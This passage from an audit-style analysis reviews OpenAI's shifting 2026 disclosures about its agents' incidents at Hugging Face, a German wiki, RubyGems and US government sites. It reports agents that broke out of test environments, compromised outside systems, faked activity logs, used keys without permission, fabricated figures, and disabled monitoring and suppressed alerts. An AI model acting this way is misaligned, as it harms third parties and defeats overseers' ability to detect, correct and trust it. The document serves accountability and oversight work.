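| 29 July | OpenAI | The security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research were checking its work |
| 26 August | OpenAI; METR and Redwood | A technical report with warning signs from May; a separate report on the agents' behaviour |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring |
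| 11 September | Outside researchers | OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a software registry, in May |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Six more incidents, and a framework for disclosing others |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites |
| 16 November | California's Attorney General | A lawsuit against OpenAI |

OpenAI handled its July page fairly well. It added dated updates above the original text and left that text in place. But the last update is dated 29 July, so readers of the page won't learn that OpenAI later gave a different account of how it detected the activity.

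The July updates also drew demands for more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were already making these demands on 24 July, when OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date.

### Which organisations the models reached

In its first post, OpenAI (2026) named Hugging Face as the only outside victim. The 28 July update added four accounts on four other services, plus "a few" accounts that models had entered during other tests. The update counts as filling a gap in the first post because OpenAI had said it was still investigating.

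It is harder to tell who prompted the addition. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said on the same day that OpenAI's agent had reached its systems. OpenAI's update didn't name Modal. The auditor can't tell which statement came first without the time of each.

Hugging Face changed its account too. Forlini noticed that it had quietly edited its post on 29 July to clarify that the agent had compromised only an application that a Modal customer ran on Modal's platform, not the platform itself. An auditor should therefore save copies of the victim's pages as well as the developer's.

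In its August technical report, OpenAI described the Modal application and an account on a storage service that it called Organization 1. It did not match either to one of the four accounts in the July update, and the report's section on other organisations left out the two accounts that the models had supposedly only read. The auditor should ask for a list of all four accounts, with the date OpenAI notified each owner.

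The wiki and RubyGems incidents came to light next, both through outsiders. Then, in late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the disclosure followed a review of the models' behaviour, so OpenAI appears to have found these interactions itself.

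In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's four were accounts within a single incident, and Bonta's 80 may include incidents that affected nobody outside the company, so it would be wrong to say that the total had grown from four to 80.

### How OpenAI detected the activity

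OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would assume OpenAI had caught that attack, but the August report gives a different account.

| Date in July | What happened, according to the August report |
|---|---|
| 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ended |
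| 16 | Hugging Face published its notice |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its models were probably responsible |

OpenAI acknowledged in August that the activity behind the 19 July alert was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its staff did discover something internally, but only six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face told the public.

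The July sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" means everything the models did that month, but misleading if it means the attack just described. OpenAI did not completely hide the order of events, since the same post opened with Hugging Face's earlier disclosure and credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems. OpenAI also connected the activity to its models before anyone had publicly accused it.

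The difference is material because an official deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would want to know that its monitoring had not caught an attack on another company.

OpenAI would get little credit for the correction under the NRC's standards. On 29 July, Forlini listed the date of OpenAI's discovery as one of the main unanswered questions and cited a Reuters report that staff saw the first signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI supplied the dates four weeks later but did not mention that they changed the meaning of its first post.

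In their independent review, METR and Redwood found faked activity logs, which add concealment to OpenAI's July description of models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. But the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the dates of detection still depend mainly on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike validated key findings, though OpenAI's lawyers had hired it to assist them.

### Whether anything comparable had happened

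On 28 July, OpenAI gave a carefully worded assurance that, based on its review so far, it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident, which involved the compromise of a whole platform.

Besides the break-in, the same update mentioned accounts that models had entered during other tests. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on 20 July OpenAI had also described pausing an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

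The wiki and RubyGems episodes are the best test of the assurance. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) gives the researchers' figures for DseWiki, a German site for programmers. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) gives the dates and number of packages for RubyGems. Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents were linked to a cyberattack on RubyGems* reports the damage at RubyGems and the number of agents at Hugging Face.

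| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9–13 July | 11 May–2 July | 5 May–18 June, mostly 11–12 May |
| Recorded activity | About 17,600 actions | 14,666 edits | Over 2,000 packages in two days |
| Agents | As many as 1,200 | 3,103 | Unknown |
| Effect | Access to production systems and private data | Agents used the site as a message board, and its moderator had to delete pages | New registrations closed for four days; RubyGems found no evidence of stolen user keys |

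The assurance seems accurate about severity, because nothing known about the wiki or RubyGems is as serious as access to another company's production systems. The claim about scale is weaker. Server actions and wiki edits aren't directly comparable, but the wiki episode lasted far longer and apparently involved more than twice as many agents.

OpenAI seems to have since narrowed the claim. In the introduction to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has added to each month, OpenAI writes that Hugging Face "remains the most severe activity of this kind" it has identified. The claim no longer includes the word "scale". The change may be only stylistic, but the register should record it as a narrower claim with no reason given.

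Whether the assurance was also candid depends on what OpenAI knew on 28 July. Seetharaman and Satter broke the wiki story for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. The article appeared on 4 September, five and a half weeks after the assurance, so the officials could have learned of the incident before or after 28 July.

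An auditor may be able to settle this without OpenAI's help. The researchers told Reuters that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki after the episode. If the site's server logs record those visits, the first one would show that someone at the company knew by that date. OpenAI doesn't control those logs. The auditor should secure a copy quickly, since a small site may not keep them for long.

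Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possibilities: OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it had found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. There is at least one more possibility, that OpenAI staff had seen agents using RubyGems without realising this was the attack RubyGems' operators had reported in May.

None of these is reassuring. The RubyGems team had announced the attack publicly on 12 May, and hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. On 28 July OpenAI had also promised to keep notifying the owners of services its models had entered. If it knew about RubyGems by then, it broke that promise for more than six weeks.

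### When OpenAI staff first saw warning signs

The July posts contain nothing about earlier warnings. The August report contains several:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
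- On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The first of these came eight weeks before OpenAI's first post. Agents kept using the German wiki for more than five weeks after it, so a quicker response in May might have limited that episode too.

OpenAI said the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July incident. This is plausible, because different teams had seen different parts of the problem, but the explanation covers only 5 and 6 July. OpenAI has not stated when those leaders learned about the May observation, or whether the people who wrote the 21 July post knew about it.

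On 26 August, OpenAI published two documents that describe its own fault differently. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary for general readers, says they "should have", which admits a failure rather than only a possibility. An auditor should ask which wording is the company's position and review the drafts of both documents.

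OpenAI's August report dated one observation to late May, and the September disclosures may give a more exact date. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists 25 May as the discovery date for at least three of the six incidents, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that in one of the six, models used a software repository as a message board. If that incident is among the three, it could be the observation in the August report.

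The public evidence fits carelessness better than concealment. Staff recorded the warnings, and on-call responders made a poor decision about one of them. OpenAI also disclosed the May observation without any outsider having raised it, so the disclosure counts as self-found. It earns full credit for promptness only if the people responsible for the July posts learned of the observation shortly before the August report.

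### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI's first explanation, that its July findings were preliminary, is a good one for the facts about Hugging Face, because the company published a day after connecting its models to the break-in. It doesn't cover facts that staff already knew in May or June, unless whoever wrote the post hadn't yet heard about them.

OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity "wasn't related to Hugging Face" and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. But the August report does describe other unrelated activity, including agents' misuse of Hugging Face accounts in May during separate work and a July attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in. OpenAI wrote that it included the July attack to give a more complete account. Including the wiki activity would have served the same purpose, although the wiki belonged to a different organisation.

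OpenAI also declined to comment on the researchers' findings before publication because the researchers and Reuters had refused to let the company read them, which was a fair reason. OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after publication.

Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to investigate more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. That denial doesn't cover resistance from anyone else.

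OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", as Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey reported for Reuters. Digital Trends adds that the tasks included filling in spreadsheets and writing reports. The tasks may well have been benign, but the agents' methods forced the platform's operators to turn away new users for four days.

The two sides also disagree about what the agents attempted. Kitts and colleagues believe that they tried to steal users' keys through a previously unknown flaw, but OpenAI said it couldn't verify this. The researchers worked only from the packages the agents had left in public, while OpenAI presumably holds at least some records of the agents' reasoning, so it is much better placed to find out. Its statement began "Based on our review" and came out the same day the researchers published, so an auditor should ask when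 that review took place.

OpenAI's broadest explanation is that the industry had no agreed standard for reporting misalignment. On 5 September the company wrote that it was "past time" to define one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI had first treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, and there are existing habits for reporting those, but the wiki case looked like odd behaviour during training.

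The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but the wiki incident may not be serious enough to qualify. The lack of a standard explains why no deadline applied, but not why OpenAI left a website owner to clean up after its agents without telling the owner who was responsible.

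### The six incidents and the new deadlines

The six incidents of 16 September were milder. In one, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. In another, a model used an exposed key, without permission, to try to look up earnings figures. When that failed, it made the figures up. OpenAI said the cases should not be taken as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

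ITPro reports that OpenAI also conceded its past disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under its new framework, any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
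| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, including cases that may require notifying outsiders | None |

OpenAI took much longer to publish the six incidents than either target allows. It had discovered the most recent on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and the oldest on 25 May, 114 days before. OpenAI had not yet adopted the targets, so these delays broke no commitment, but they are a useful baseline for judging later reports.

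The auditor also needs to separate the date of an event from the date of its discovery. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from October 2025 in which a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it. Financial Express says that what appears to be the same case was discovered on 25 May 2026. Both dates can be right, and together they suggest that nobody noticed the incident for about seven months.

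The framework's main weakness is that one of its tracks has no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki and RubyGems incidents probably would have too, because both involved outsiders. The deadlines therefore apply mostly to incidents with no outside victim. OpenAI could fix this by promising a short notice within 12 business days on every track, followed by the full report.

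### Who found each change

| Claim | Earlier version | Later version | Change | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the July incident | Hugging Face | Four accounts on other services as well | Gap filled | OpenAI, though Modal spoke out the same day |
| Organisations in other incidents | "A few" accounts, owners not named | German wiki | Claim widened | Outside researchers |
| As above | As above | RubyGems | Claim widened | Outside researchers |
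| As above | As above | Two US government agencies | Claim widened | OpenAI |
| Detection | "Internally", no date | Alert on 19 July about other activity | Misleading statement corrected without notice | Journalists had asked for the date |
| Comparable activity | Nothing as severe or as large | Nothing as severe | Claim narrowed | Not stated |
| First warning signs | Absent | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Gap filled | OpenAI |
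| Status of the stronger model | "Pre-release" | Research prototype never meant for release | Error corrected | Not stated |
| Six further incidents | Absent | Published 16 September | New events | OpenAI |

In the row on the stronger model, the two statements cover different systems. On 28 July OpenAI assured readers that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it added that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had been involved in the 19 July activity on OpenAI's own systems. The statements don't contradict each other, but anyone who had taken the first as reassurance about the next release would have wanted to know about that model's involvement.

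Under the review rule proposed earlier, two errors found by outsiders within a year are enough to trigger a review. The wiki and RubyGems cases are omissions, and each should have its own incident record. Both also changed the answer to the question of whether comparable activity had occurred, so a regulator should have ordered a review by 11 September. The METR and Redwood report can't serve as that review. A new review would need to cover how OpenAI searches its logs for past incidents and who inside the company decides what to disclose.

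### How regulators responded

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the break-in on 21 July, so if the officials were right, it told them within about a day.

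On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission had since received a formal incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. ABC Color's headline linked the report to the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* made clear that the report covered Hugging Face, not the wiki. A spokesperson also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report for RubyGems but was in contact with the AI Office about it. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

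The Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September. In October it disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. As of mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the act, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

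American officials took longer to send formal demands but have since gone further. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent the company questions to answer by 24 September, citing a Time article in which an OpenAI employee referred to related incidents inside the company. At the end of the month a Federal Trade Commission official told Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI.

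California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena covering other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, reportedly for public nuisance and unfair competition. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum.

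In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that the full extent of its violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. Of the two, only ignoring the signs implies that the people responsible understood them.

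OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its disclosure framework. No court has yet tested either side's account.

Associated Press also reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents could also do this in the spring, finding nothing else in OpenAI's alerts would be poor evidence that nothing else had happened.

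### What an auditor could have concluded

On 29 July an auditor could have concluded that OpenAI's models were responsible, that Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems, and that OpenAI had properly marked its account as incomplete. There was no good evidence of bad faith. The auditor should still have told OpenAI to preserve its records, and asked for the date of the first internal warning and a list of every other case under review. If that list already included the wiki or RubyGems, OpenAI's assurance about severity and scale would look selective.

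By 26 August the auditor could have found that OpenAI had missed at least three warnings, and that its first post gave a misleading impression of how it had detected the activity. The evidence supported a finding of carelessness in responding to the warnings, but did not show that anyone had deliberately left the May observation out of the July posts. A message forwarding that observation to the authors before 21 July, or a draft that mentioned it, would change this.

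By 18 September the auditor could no longer treat OpenAI's public list of incidents as complete. The company had said nothing about the wiki and, if Reuters' sources were right, had knowingly left it out. For RubyGems, the evidence didn't show whether OpenAI's search had missed the incident or the company had decided not to disclose it.

| Confidential record | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Messages from the team that saw the message board in May | Who knew, and whether they warned the people running the tests |
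| Drafts and approvals of the 21 and 28 July statements | Whether OpenAI removed anything its staff knew to be important |
| The internal file on the wiki | Whether OpenAI knew about it when it gave its assurance |
| The review behind the RubyGems statement | Whether OpenAI found the attack before the researchers did |
| The incident report sent to Brussels, with any updates | Whether OpenAI told the Commission more than it told the public, and when |
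| The list behind Bonta's 80 incidents | How many affected outsiders, and how many OpenAI had disclosed |

OpenAI may argue that lawyers' advice and some of CrowdStrike's work are legally privileged. A regulator can make progress without that material by asking for the original alerts, tickets and messages, which staff created as part of their normal work.
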